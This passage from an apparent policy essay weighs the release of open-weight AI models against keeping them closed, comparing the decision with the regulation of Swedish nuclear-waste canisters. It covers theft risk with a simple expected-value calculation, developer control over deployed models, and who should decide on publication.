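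This is the most serious argument for release because it concerns the remedy, which is correcting or withdrawing a model. A developer can do that only if it keeps power over everyone who uses the model, and it can use that power for other purposes. Keeping canisters retrievable gives nobody such power over the public. Someone who accepts this argument would give d a much higher value in the inequality.

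The usual reply is to restrict only the most dangerous models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes leaving its two lower tiers open and withholding weights only in the third, where the developer's ability to monitor, update and shut down the model matters most. People could still run good models privately and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. But the third tier contains the most powerful systems, so this would limit the concentration of power without preventing it. Public oversight of the companies that hold those models would have to address the concentration that remains.

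Another version of the argument is about competition between countries. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones rather than leave the field to China. Good American models might well attract honest users, but they would not stop a criminal from using GLM-5.3, which has already been released.

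### Theft and misuse of closed models

The companies behind the letter also point out that closed models are not safe by default. Thieves can steal the weights, customers can misuse the service, and outsiders may never learn of a failure. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts.

The example supports both sides. Anthropic's screening did not prevent all misuse, but the company noticed the misuse and could act. If the same people had used a downloaded model, probably nobody would have known.

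The risk of theft weakens the case for keeping weights closed but does not remove it. Suppose thieves have a chance s of stealing the weights while the developer hosts the model, and that a theft does as much harm as publication. The remedy is worth keeping if p(1 − s)(L − R) is greater than d. With the earlier invented figures and p = 0.01, a 20 per cent chance of theft lowers the expected benefit from 9 to 7.2, well above 2. Publication would become the better choice only if theft were more than about 78 per cent likely. Assuming equal harm favours publication, because a spy agency that steals a model has good reasons not to share it with every criminal.

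### Who should decide

By 2026 many people on both sides accepted that capable models need testing before release. They disagreed about whether testing should be compulsory and what should happen after a bad result. The letter's signatories, who numbered more than 70 after Google and OpenAI joined, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Many of them profit when customers run models themselves; Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips. Anthropic, which profits when customers use its closed models, did not sign. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in every country.

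*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on rules in several countries, favours openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. This position is the closest to that of the Swedish court, which wanted evidence about the canister before the government decided.

SKB had to persuade a regulator, a court and a government that its repository was safe, and critics of its copper canisters had years to object. Z.ai and OpenAI, however, decided for themselves that their models were safe enough to publish. OpenAI consulted outside reviewers but was free to reject their advice.
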